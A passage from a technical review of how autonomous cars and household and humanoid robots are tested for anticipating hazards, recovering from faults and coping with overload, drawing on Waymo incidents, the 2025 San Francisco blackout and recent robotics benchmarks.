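where the ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to its end. With invented values of 0.3 seconds for a and 0.7 for b, a child who bursts into view within 0.2 seconds gets a response after 0.44 seconds. A car that takes two seconds to drift across a lane line gets one after 1.7. Lowering a makes the imaginary driver quicker and the test harder, and Waymo sets a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

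In *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put both drivers in the responder role in 16 conflicts from the fatal crashes. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model driver prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. A difference of two crashes out of 16 is small, but the software also had the lower injury risk in every case.

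These figures deliberately exclude anticipation. The model driver starts each conflict at the tested car's own speed and position, because the researchers wanted to isolate what happens once a conflict has begun. As a result, a car that hits someone can do better relative to its benchmark than a car that stops. Suppose a car approaches the child behind the van at 13 metres per second and reacts in 0.3 seconds. It hits her at 3.7 metres per second. A model driver with a 0.5-second delay, starting at the same speed, hits her at about 7, so the car beats the human standard. Another car approaches at 10 metres per second and reacts in 0.5 seconds. Both it and the model driver stop in time, so it only matches the standard.

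Waymo then used the model as a pass mark. Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it ran more than 13,000 conflict scenarios, including pedestrians appearing from behind double-parked trucks. To pass, its software had to do at least as well as the model in each group of related scenarios, and it did. Kusano and colleagues describe a case in which a new release braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians, where the previous one had braked lightly and passed close by. The more cautious release had more simulated collisions. But the earlier braking also changed when the model driver reacted, so the new release ended up with only one more collision relative to the model, and Waymo accepted it. Waymo says these tests are one of several methods it uses to judge readiness, and others may cover how its cars behave before a conflict.

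The gap became a public issue on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) says she got out of the last of five queued vehicles and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. She had minor injuries. The car had been going 17 miles an hour where the limit was 25, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-an-hour school zone.

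In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo stated that its car had braked to under 6 miles an hour before hitting the girl, and that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14. If that figure comes from the NIEON model, as the description suggests, the hypothetical driver was also travelling at 17 when the girl appeared. The comparison is good evidence that the car reacted quickly, but it does not show whether 17 was a sensible speed beside a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

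By a rough calculation, a car still travelling at the school-zone speed of 15 miles an hour would have stopped just before reaching her, assuming the same braking and that she ran out at the same point. Under steady braking, the distance a car covers is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. That difference is 17² − 6², or 253, for slowing from 17 to 6 miles an hour, and 15², or 225, for stopping from 15.

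In NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the children and the double-parked vehicles, which is a question about anticipation. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports Philip Koopman's view that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted earlier and avoided the panic stop. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, defends Waymo in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, pointing out that its cars keep to the speed limit in school zones and many people do not. They can both be right because Koopman is comparing the car with a good driver, while Riggs is comparing Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers.

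A reference driver that covered anticipation would have to choose its own speed before anything happened. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) models driving in roughly this way, building on old experiments in which people drove wearing a helmet whose visor repeatedly blocked their view. Drivers became less certain about the road while the visor was down, and they adjusted their speed, or how long they went without looking, to limit this uncertainty. A parked van blocks the view in a similar way. But people pass parked vans at very different speeds, and someone would still have to decide which drivers the car should match.

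### Precautions in household tasks

For household robots, anticipation often shows in the order of actions. Suppose a robot finds that a plate is dirty, puts an apple on it and then wipes the plate. The apple ends up on a clean plate, so the robot passes a check of the final state, even though the apple has touched the dirt.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) would catch this. The benchmark has 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 risks, and it tests agents that choose one action at a time using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. It links each risk to a risky step and a condition that makes that step safe. For about 94 risks, the condition must already hold when the agent takes the step. For example, a plate must be clean before the agent puts an apple on it. For the other 294 or so, the agent must do something after the step, such as turning the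 stove off when it has finished cooking.

Precautions measure anticipation when the agent must take them before the hazard arises. In one task, a bottle of oil is on the stove. There is no fire hazard until the agent lights the burner, so a careful agent moves the bottle first.

The main safety score, called safety recall, is

(triggered conditions that the agent met) / (all triggered conditions),

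and a condition is triggered only if the agent takes the risky step. Lu and colleagues calculate it separately for precautions before and after. They also record how many tasks the agent completed, and how many it completed with every triggered condition met. They gave each agent one of three reminders: a general one to consider hazards, an instruction to list the risks before planning, or the exact safety conditions.

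| Model and reminder | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Precautions before | Precautions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general | 81% | 34% | 17% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, list the risks | 54% | 34% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o, exact conditions | 76% | 68% | 94% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general | 79% | 43% | 30% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, list the risks | 75% | 53% | 63% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact conditions | 66% | 59% | 100% | 89% |

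With only a general reminder, both models usually took the precautions needed after a risky step but rarely those needed before it. GPT-4o met 82% of the later conditions and 17% of the earlier ones. When the researchers told it exactly what to check, it met 94% of the earlier ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that the agents can carry out precautions but fail to notice that they need them, and the results support this. Both models are old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest.

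The benchmark counts only triggered conditions, so an agent that gets almost nothing done can still have an excellent score. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, met 100% of the precautions before risky steps when it was given the exact conditions, but it finished under 2% of its tasks and had probably reached very few of those steps. The benchmark also covers only hazards that the agent's own actions create, because nobody else moves about in the simulated homes. It cannot test whether a robot would turn a pan handle inwards in case a child ran into the kitchen.

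IS-Bench also lacks matched versions of its tasks with the hazard removed. An agent that wiped every plate without checking whether it was dirty would get full marks for that precaution.

### Needless caution

The main objection to all these tests is that they reward excessive caution. LAW's perfect score for slowing in advance is one example, and Luo and colleagues produced another deliberately. When they trained ReCogDrive without the pedestrian-free twins, it learned to brake indiscriminately. Its collision-avoidance score rose from 0.75 to 0.94, but its progress when no pedestrian appeared fell from 0.67 to 0.22.

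Timid driving annoys passengers and causes problems for other people, such as the San Francisco fire crews obstructed by stationary robotaxis. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a San Francisco resident recalls sitting in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. Waymo's cars have since become more assertive, and she now finds them as good as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass other cars so closely that she notices.

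Defenders of anticipation tests reply that testers should score false alarms and obstruction alongside caution. This works only if testers define a false alarm carefully. If a child steps out from behind one van in a million, 999,999 slowdowns will look needless afterwards, although slowing down may have been right every time. A false alarm is better defined as slowing when the cue is absent, as on the open road, or slowing far more than the cue justifies. Luo and colleagues use something close to the second definition. Their models learn from the example of an expert driver slowing for a parked vehicle whether or not a pedestrian appears, and only excessive braking counts against a model.

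Ma and colleagues measured the trade-off between safety and progress. The table shows results for five planners in the 61 cases where a planner could avoid the pedestrian only by seeing them earlier or approaching more slowly. The last column gives the distance each planner typically covered in four seconds with the pedestrian removed.

| Planner | Collisions | Distance in four seconds |
|---|---|---|
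| Basic car-following program | 100% | 40.9 m |
| The same program, driving more slowly | 12% | 23.9 m |
| The same program, braking for imagined hazards | 24% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed | 84% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver | 74% | 45.6 m |

Driving slower prevented most of the collisions but reduced the distance covered by about 40%. The program that anticipated hidden pedestrians collided more often and covered less distance than the one that simply drove slowly. When the hidden hazard was another vehicle, the anticipating program still collided more often (in 16% of cases, against 11%) but covered more distance (49 metres, against 37). Anticipating particular hazards should in principle sacrifice less distance than driving slowly throughout, but these results show that this holds only if the planner anticipates well.

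Testers can also check whether a safer agent is merely a slower one by comparing agents at equal progress. Ma and colleagues trained LatentDriver on examples of safe manoeuvres and tested it on cases where a good reaction was enough to avoid a collision. Its collision rate was 24%, compared with 78% for a version trained only on ordinary driving, but it also covered less ground. They then looked only at the cases where it travelled at least as far as the other version when no hazard was present. In those cases, the collision rates were 42% and 77%, so slower driving accounts for some of the improvement and better avoidance for the rest.

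Scoring both sides still doesn't determine how much caution is enough. Slowing from 13 to 10 metres per second over a 30-metre stretch beside a van adds about 0.7 seconds. If a child steps out at the critical moment once in a million passes, a fleet that always slows down adds about 190 hours of travel time for each child it avoids hitting at 25 kilometres an hour. Most people would probably accept that delay, but at one in a billion it rises to about 22 years, which many would not accept. The odds are far higher outside a school at drop-off time than beside a motorway, so a test that allowed the same speed past every parked van would be too lax outside the school and too strict beside the motorway.

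## Measuring recovery

Even a robot that anticipates hazards well will eventually get bumped or lose its grip on something. Recovery is easier to observe than anticipation because something visibly goes wrong first. But a single recovery score can hide a late alarm or a second failure a few seconds after the first.

### The stages of a recovery

Suppose a robot carries an empty plastic cup across a kitchen in a 40-second test. After ten seconds, a tester knocks the cup out of the robot's gripper. The robot drives on for two seconds before it notices the cup is gone. It takes one second to find the cup on the floor and another to choose between picking it up, fetching a different cup and calling for help. Four seconds later it has the cup again and sets off at half speed with a poor grip. The cup slips out after six seconds. The robot picks it up in two seconds and carries it at normal speed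 until the test ends.

| Stage | In the example | Time | What else testers can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the departure | Notices that the cup has gone | 2 s | Missed faults and false alarms |
| Diagnosing it | Finds the cup on the floor | 1 s | How often the robot identifies the right fault and object |
| Choosing a response | Decides to pick it up | 1 s | Computing time, and whether the response could have worked |
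| Returning to acceptable operation | Has the cup in its gripper | 4 s | Movements, energy, contact forces and human help |
| Staying there | Keeps hold of the cup | 6 s | How often the fault comes back |

To time detection, testers need to know when the trouble started. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) defines the failure time as the moment the robot makes an obvious mistake, or stalls so badly that someone or something has to intervene. The detection time is the moment the detector's failure score first crosses its alarm threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares the two times for several detectors. An earlier detector, SAFE-MLP, was late in three of four settings. In one of them, its alarms came an average of 27% of the run's length after the failure.

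A short detection time means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that sounds an alarm at the start of every run would be fast but useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also points out this problem.

Whether an alarm comes in time depends on what the robot can do in response. *RESCUE* (2026) revisited 66 failed runs of a simulated robot arm and restarted it from saved moments. Only 14 of the runs had a moment from which the robot could recover by simply carrying on. When it was given another way to intervene, the number of recoverable runs rose to 34. In runs where the robot dropped the object, the last moment from which it could recover by carrying on typically came 34 steps before the drop, so an alarm triggered by the drop would have been too late.

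### Two scores for one dropped cup

One way to score the whole episode is to add up the performance lost between the disturbance and the return to normal. Let Q(t) be the robot's performance at time t. In the cup example, Q is 1 when the robot carries the cup at normal speed, 0.5 when it carries it at half speed, and 0 when it doesn't have the cup. The loss is

L = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁,

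where t₀ is the moment of the disturbance and t₁ the moment of return. On a graph, this is the area between the performance curve and the line for normal performance above it. Earthquake engineers use the same idea to describe how a damaged city gets its services back.

The robot loses 8 seconds of work after the first drop, 3 while it moves at half speed (6 × 0.5), and 2 after the second drop, for a total of 13 seconds. If the tester counted the first pick-up as the return to normal, the loss would be only 8 seconds. Testers therefore need to set the rule for t₁, the time of return to normal, before the test. For example, they could define it as the start of ten seconds of normal performance.

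The area also doesn't distinguish short, severe failures from long, mild ones, so eight seconds of complete failure and 80 seconds at 90% performance give the same result. A robot gets a worse score if it sensibly slows down after dropping something. The score doesn't reflect how much harm a failure could cause, and would still be 13 if the cup had been full of hot coffee.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use two numbers instead. STL is signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating requirements about quantities that change over time. The tester chooses a requirement φ, a deadline α for restoring it, and a period β for which it must then hold. The specification is

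¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ,

which means that φ is false until some moment within the deadline α, and from that moment it holds for at least β. If t_rec is the time taken to restore φ, and t_dur the time for which φ then holds, the score is the pair

(α − t_rec, t_dur − β).

The first number is the recoverability and the second the durability. Positive values mean that the robot met the limit with time to spare.

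For the dropped cup, let φ be "the cup is in the gripper", and set both limits to ten seconds. After the first drop, the robot takes 8 seconds to restore φ and keeps it for 6, so its score is (2, −4). It beats the deadline by two seconds but loses the cup again four seconds too soon. After the second drop, it scores (8, 4). These scores show that the first grip was the weak point, which the total of 13 seconds does not. They don't reflect the slow driving, because φ is only about the gripper.

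Chen and colleagues deliberately keep recoverability and durability as separate numbers. A score of (2, 5) has worse recoverability than (3, 3) but better durability, so they keep both scores. But they rank any pair that meets both limits above one that misses a limit, so (1, 1) ranks above (−2, 3).

Near the end of a recording, durability can also look worse than it is. In one simulation, a delivery drone stayed below its height limit throughout a 130-second flight. Its worst score was still (4, −4), because no time was left at the end for the requirement to hold. Testers can avoid this by recording for longer than the period they score.

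Average recovery times have a related problem, because some robots never recover. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) measures the time from a small knock until the robot's next action is close to what it would have been without the knock. The researchers set aside runs that failed within half a second or ran out of time, then took the median of the rest. Suppose one robot recovers from two drops out of ten, in two seconds each, and another recovers from all ten in four seconds each. By that median, the first robot looks better. The researchers also plot survival curves, which keep the unfinished recoveries in the calculation. But these curves usually rest on the assumption that the runs set aside would have gone on to recover like the others, which is unlikely for a run that has already failed. (A household benchmark from August 2026 has its own formula for the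 cost of recovery.)

### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers deliberately introduce a fault to see how a robot copes, rather than waiting for it to make a mistake. They know exactly when the fault began, and they can give every robot the same one. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), for instance, tests each method with the same shifted objects and misplaced grippers, at the same moments of the same tasks.

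Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, injected faults into the arithmetic of AI agents. They wanted to reduce robots' battery use by running the processor at a lower voltage, but this makes it flip bits, the ones and zeros in its calculations. Their main test agent, JARVIS-1, plays the video game Minecraft. A language model plans the subtasks, and a smaller controller picks each action. The researchers flipped random bits in the planner and the controller separately and repeated every trial at least 100 times.

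The planner's success rate collapsed at about two flipped bits per 100 million, while the controller's didn't collapse until about one in 10,000, a rate 5,000 times as high. This is partly because the planner issues one set of instructions for many steps, so a single bad instruction can send the agent off on the wrong task for a long time. The controller chooses again at every step and can correct an earlier error. The planner also has a few unusually large values in its calculations, which make errors spread further. Errors mostly made the agent wander slightly off course while it was looking for trees, but they could ruin the attempt while it was chopping one down.

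Xie and colleagues use "resilience" to mean how many errors a system can tolerate before it performs worse, which is robustness in Woods's scheme. They counted successes and steps but did not time recovery from any single error. With their protective measures in place, they cut computing energy by 40.6% on average without making the agent worse at its tasks.

Wang, Lu and colleagues, in *ARGUS*, use the word for something closer to Hollnagel's monitoring and responding. For them, a resilient driving system keeps watching for hazards, adapts to them and recovers quickly enough to go on driving safely. ARGUS, published in 2025, is a program that runs alongside an end-to-end driving system, meaning one that uses a single model to turn camera images into a planned path. It works in four steps:

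1. It predicts where the car and everything around it will be over the next three seconds.
2. It checks for collisions and missed stop signals, and for a car that has halted where no signal requires it.
3. If enough warnings build up, a simpler rule-based driver takes over, and brakes or steers around the obstacle.
4. It hands control back once the original system's plans have looked safe for a set period.

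Wang and colleagues tested ARGUS with three driving systems on 240 simulated routes and report that it prevented 64.38% of violations. This figure is the average of six percentage reductions, covering collisions, missed stop signals and stalls on two sets of routes. On the 220 shorter routes, stalls fell by 75% and collisions by 51%. One of the systems, UniAD, went from 10.7 collisions per kilometre to 4.9. The routes are deliberately hazardous, but a collision about every 200 metres is still far from safe. Collisions fell by only 57% even when the researchers gave ARGUS exact information about its surroundings, so better perception would not have eliminated them.

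The scores that Wang and colleagues call resilience metrics are mostly outcome measures, such as the share of routes that a car finishes without a violation. They show that ARGUS helped, but not how long each recovery took or whether the original system drove any better once it had control again.

### Dropped objects and missed grasps

According to *CARE* (2026), most tests of robot arms start each run from a preset position and offer little chance to see a robot recover from a mistake halfway through. Several groups have recently built tests for this kind of recovery.

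In *DiMuRe*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2026) added nine kinds of disturbance to a set of simulated tasks. Some move, bump or tip over an object, and others make a held object slip, push the arm back or shift the place where the object should go. They compared a robot's original program with two versions that had extra ways to recover. The first could reuse parts of the program or run ready-made skills, such as a fresh grasp. The second could also have a language model write a new plan.

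| Version | Undisturbed tasks completed | Disturbed tasks completed | Average time per disturbed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 100% | 58.7% | 4.7 s |
| With quick repairs | 100% | 77.7% | 5.5 s |
| With quick repairs and replanning | 100% | 81.9% | 19.6 s |

All three versions would have tied on an ordinary success rate, but a difference of 23 percentage points appeared when they were tested with disturbances. Quick repairs took less than two seconds in the runs that used them, whereas replanning took 63 seconds on average. The version with replanning was also allowed up to 40% more steps, which may account for some of its lead over quick repairs alone.

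The figures for disturbed tasks include runs in which the disturbance never happened or made no difference, so they are not recovery rates. Yi and colleagues picked out 161 runs in which the recordings showed when a fault began. The version with quick repairs responded in time in 126 runs and completed the task in 94 of those. Late or missing responses (35 runs) were about as common as timely responses that did not save the task (32). All the runs were simulated, and the researchers had selected the cases during development.

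In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which HazardArena also tests. They let the robot begin normally, caused a failure, confirmed it, and only then scored the recovery. Without the confirmation, a robot that had only become better at reaching for objects could appear to have become better at recovering. In simulation, they held the gripper open for about a second just as the robot tried to grasp. An existing model, π0.5, then completed about 15% of its tasks. A version they had trained on failures and corrections completed 37% in standard scenes and 43% in randomised ones.

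They also tested real two-armed robots while a person moved objects, got in the way or made the grip slip. After training with four times the original amount of recovery data, the success rate under this interference on pouring water and folding a towel rose from 20% to 75%. But it also rose from 35% to 80% when nobody interfered, so much of the gain came from being better at pouring and folding. With the original amount of recovery data, the average success rate across four tasks under interference rose only from 20% to 30%. Each figure is based on about ten trials per task.

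Other researchers add recovery to an existing model without changing it, or train a separate model to help it. *FailSafe* (2025) generated failures together with the movements that would correct them, and used these to train a helper model. In simulation, the helper improved three existing models by up to 22.6% on average. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports that its method cut failures on long tasks by 19%, 30% and 48% for three models. Such percentages are hard to interpret without the original failure rates. The 30% cut, for π0.5, amounts to 1.6 percentage points, because that model failed only about 5% of the time to begin with. On runs that were not used to choose the settings, the gain was 0.7 points.

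### Falling humanoids

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoco*, kicked a 64.5-kilogram humanoid robot 47 times while it stood still. It kept its balance five times, fell and got up 34 times, and shut down eight times to protect its hardware. The robot got up from every fall in which its controller kept running, a recovery rate of 100%, and took 2.6 seconds on average. But it ended up on its feet after only 83% of the kicks, and this figure is more useful to anyone who would have to lift the robot after a fall.

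To recover from a fall on its way somewhere, a robot must stand up and resume its course. Fu and colleagues also kicked the robot 21 times while it walked or ran. It kept going 16 times, fell and then resumed its course four times, and shut down once. In their simulated push tests, a recovery likewise counted only if the robot returned to its commanded speed. A controller trained without examples of human movement was the worst at recovering in these simulations, but it would have done best in a test of ordinary walking because it followed speed commands more accurately than any other version. It never got up in trials that began with the robot lying on the floor, and it recovered in only 8% of the push tests.

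A faster recovery isn't necessarily better. HoST, a controller that specialises in standing up, got the simulated robot to its feet in 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.0 for ReLoco. But the robot's joints did more than three times as much mechanical work with HoST, so a person standing nearby might prefer ReLoco's slower recovery.

In *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured whether robots stay up after they stand. In simulation, a robot with a depth camera stood up in 91% of trials and stayed up in 89%. Without the camera, it stood up in 74% and stayed up in 61%, so nearly one in five of its recoveries did not last. In tests on a real robot, the version without vision sometimes stood up only after its upper body had hit something in a way the researchers considered unsafe. They conclude that recovery success alone does not describe fall safety.

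Recovery also depends on the robot's surroundings. *ROOF* (2026) tested whether a humanoid placed on the floor could stand within 20 seconds and then stay up for three seconds. It succeeded every time on open, flat ground but in only 95 of 150 attempts beneath obstacles such as boards, boxes and a table. It usually failed when something could trap a limb, such as a ladder under a board.

These studies measure what happens to the robot. A humanoid that gets up in under three seconds would get the same recovery score whether or not it had landed on someone.

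### Stopping as a recovery

For many machines, the simplest response to trouble is to stop. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the result a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not finish its trip. A driverless car must reach this state by itself. Depending on what has gone wrong, it may stop in its lane or pull over first.

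Stopping in place and pulling over can each be dangerous in the wrong circumstances. Driverless cars in San Francisco have obstructed fire crews by standing still, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over. Investigators hired by Cruise found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is a reasonable response to a side impact, but here someone was under the car. A test that checked only whether the car reached a safe stop would have missed the misclassification.

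ARGUS treats an unexplained halt as a hazard in itself and takes over from a car that has stalled. But its crude rule counts any long stop away from a stop sign or red light as a stall, even a sensible wait behind a fire engine. Judging a stop properly requires knowing why the car stopped and who needs to get past.

Stopping can also be dangerous indoors. A delivery robot that halts in a fire exit blocks the way out, and a robot hand that freezes while closed on someone's fingers keeps squeezing. A humanoid may not be able to stop safely by switching off its motors. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), researchers cut the motor torque for half a second to imitate a power failure, and the robot had to rebalance quickly to avoid falling.

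Stops also show how much a recovery score depends on the chosen requirement. Suppose a car stands in a traffic lane for 20 minutes without touching anyone. It never broke a requirement to avoid contact, but it took 20 minutes to recover if the requirement was to keep the lane clear. The performance-loss area, calculated from progress along the route, would be 20 minutes whether the street was empty or an ambulance was waiting behind the car.

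A fairer measure would treat the stop as one step in a recovery that ends when the car drives on or somebody moves it. Testers would record where the car stopped, whom it blocked, how long it stayed and how much human help it needed. Company staff have sometimes been slow to reach stuck cars, and they may not be able to reach them all when many cars in a fleet stop at once.

### Robots that get into trouble and out again

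Recovery scores can reward robots for getting into trouble. Suppose two robots each carry 1,000 cups. Robot A drops none, while robot B drops 100 and retrieves 95. B has a recovery rate of 95%, but A has no recovery rate because it dropped nothing. A benchmark that awarded points for each recovery would rank B first, although A is better at carrying cups.

The mistake comes from averaging only the runs that contain a recovery, so the two formal measures avoid it if testers apply them to every run. A robot that never drops its cup loses no performance. Chen and colleagues set the recovery time to zero when the requirement already holds, so in the 40-second kitchen test this robot would score (10, 20) at the moment when the clumsy robot scored (2, −4).

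Still, nobody knows from these 1,000 trips what robot A would do if someone knocked the cup out of its gripper. Testers have to do it themselves, to both robots. Suppose that A then retrieves the cup 60% of the time and B 95% of the time. If people in the building knock cups loose k times per 1,000 trips, the number that each robot fails to retrieve is

A: 0.40 × k

B: 5 + 0.05 × k

The two robots leave the same number of cups on the floor when there are about 14 knocks per 1,000 trips. In a quiet office with five knocks per 1,000 trips, A leaves two cups and B about five. On a busy hospital ward with 50, A leaves 20 and B seven or eight. To choose between them, a buyer needs three numbers: how often each robot causes problems itself, how well it recovers from problems others cause, and how often those problems occur in the building.

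If the cups hold hot coffee, the choice changes again, because a dropped cup can scald someone before any recovery starts. Robot B drops 100 more cups than Robot A in either building, so A is safer in both.

Published studies rarely give all of these numbers. Fu and colleagues showed convincingly that their humanoid can get up after a kick. Their evidence on how often it falls without being kicked is about ten minutes of outdoor walking and running with no falls, which by the 3/n rule is consistent with up to 18 falls an hour. Yi and colleagues come closer by reporting undisturbed and disturbed runs side by side, but their 90 undisturbed successes are still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%.

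Imposed disturbances also make the comparison fairer, because otherwise each robot's own mistakes determine what it has to recover from. Robot B, for example, may drop its cups mostly on open floor, where they are easy to pick up. But a robot's own mistakes can be harder to recover from than disturbances imposed by a tester. If the robot dropped a cup because it misjudged the cup's position, it may make the same error when it tries to pick the cup up.

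*FailPoint-X* (2026) saves real failures in simulation and restarts every version of a robot from the middle of each one three times. Its recovery rate is therefore based on mistakes that a robot actually made, and every version starts from the same point. The paper reports ordinary task success separately, which would reveal a robot that had learned to recover from failures but become worse at its job.

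## Adapting when demand exceeds capacity

A robot that can't recover alone needs help from a person who may already be busy with other robots. Most recovery tests miss this problem because they disturb one machine at a time. The problem is central to Woods's theory of graceful extensibility, which explains why some systems adapt when demand exceeds what they planned for while others collapse.

### The theory of graceful extensibility

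The theory starts from two assumptions: resources are always finite, and conditions never stop changing. It applies to anything that can adapt, such as a robot, a technician or a whole company, and Woods calls each of these a unit. The argument has four main steps:

1. Every unit can adapt only within a limited range.
2. Sooner or later, events will fall outside that range.
3. Responding to events uses up the range. What remains is the unit's capacity for manoeuvre, and the unit reaches saturation when nothing remains.
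4. No unit has enough range for everything, so each depends on its neighbours. They can lend it capacity, or take capacity away by pursuing their own goals.

Suppose a hospital has one technician, who needs ten minutes to free a stuck robot. She can easily handle three stuck robots in a day. But if a lift fails and eight get stuck at once, she can free only six in the next hour, and the other two stay stuck in the corridors. Porters could push them aside, but that takes time from their own work. Woods calls the willingness to help "reciprocity". A unit gives up some of its limited resources now and trusts that others will do the same for it later. Porters whose managers judge them only on their own deliveries have little reason to help.

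Woods proposes measuring the risk of saturation by comparing the capacity a unit has left with what it needs for current and coming events. By this measure, the technician is at risk of saturation as soon as robots get stuck faster than one every ten minutes, even if none has waited long yet.

The hospital could make its robots more robust by programming them to use a second lift when the first one fails, so that the technician wouldn't have to step in. But this wouldn't help if both lifts failed or a software update corrupted the robots' maps. Woods cites Carlson and Doyle's finding that systems can be robust to the disturbances their designers planned for and fragile to others. He adds that as such systems grow, their average performance improves, but large collapses make up a bigger share of their failures. A failure count could therefore fall for years before a collapse.

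Woods describes three ways adaptation breaks down. In decompensation, problems grow faster than a system can respond, until it has no capacity left. Groups work at cross-purposes when each does its own job sensibly but makes the others' jobs harder. A system can also get stuck using outdated methods that suited earlier conditions.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars stopping abruptly at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of an intersection.

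Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote employee to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. These requests spiked during the blackout, and the backlog left cars stopped in the street. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and said it was now changing them to suit the size of its fleet.

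Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on 9 January a Waymo representative, citing trade secrets, refused to tell the state's Public Utilities Commission how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the commission the figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo adds that some of the stops, such as those in ordinary traffic jams, were unrelated to dark signals.

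After a city hearing in March, the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. It probably counted each stop as a separate car, since Waymo's figures average about two stops per car. But SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals matches Waymo's percentage.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, adds the city's side. Together with Waymo's filing, it gives this sequence:

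| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers start calling its hotline for emergency crews |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
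| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

### Explanations for the backlog

Before Waymo had explained the stoppages, *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by Bryant Walker Smith of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, offered three possible causes, labelled as speculation: the cars had lost their wireless connection, they had rejected the advice they received, or the company had managed its queue of requests badly. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. When that happens, answering requests in order of arrival can waste time, because a car in the middle of a jam can't use its answer until the car in front has moved.

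Waymo's account fits the third explanation best, because it describes late answers and because nearly all of the cars eventually drove on. Lost connections may still have contributed in some cases. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals.

Koopman told Fortune that this was a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software, and Smart Cities Dive reported that he considered it entirely foreseeable. A large power cut is certainly foreseeable in a city that plans for earthquakes. But the line between management and software is less clear, because managers choose how many people are available to answer the cars' requests for help, and the software determines when those requests are sent.

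Waymo's published figures don't fully explain the backlog. Seven thousand crossings over 11 hours average about 11 a minute. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all of them had been available and every crossing had produced one request, each assistant would have received one every six or seven minutes. The requests may have come in bunches, taken a long time to answer or reached only a few people on duty, and the cars may also have sent requests for other reasons. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or of staff working that evening. SFCTA says the company declined at the March hearing to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars.

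### How a queue grows

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's remote staff can clear 80 requests a minute. Normally 30 arrive each minute, but during an outage 120 do, and the queue grows by 40 a minute. After 15 minutes it contains 600 requests, so a new one waits 600 ÷ 80, or 7.5 minutes.

In general, if requests arrive at a rate λ that is higher than the rate μ at which staff clear them, a request made after t minutes waits

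W = (λ − μ)t / μ.

After an hour at the same rates, the wait would be 30 minutes. The delay also continues after demand falls. If demand drops back to 30 a minute when 600 requests are waiting, staff can reduce the queue by only 50 a minute and need 12 minutes to clear it. This may be one reason San Francisco received so many reports after Waymo suspended its service, although the cars also still had to get back through the dark streets.

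A test of one car would not find this problem, because the delay depends on how many other cars are requesting confirmation at the same time. The car reaches a dark signal, requests confirmation, gets an answer within seconds and drives across. It could do this thousands of times without a failure.

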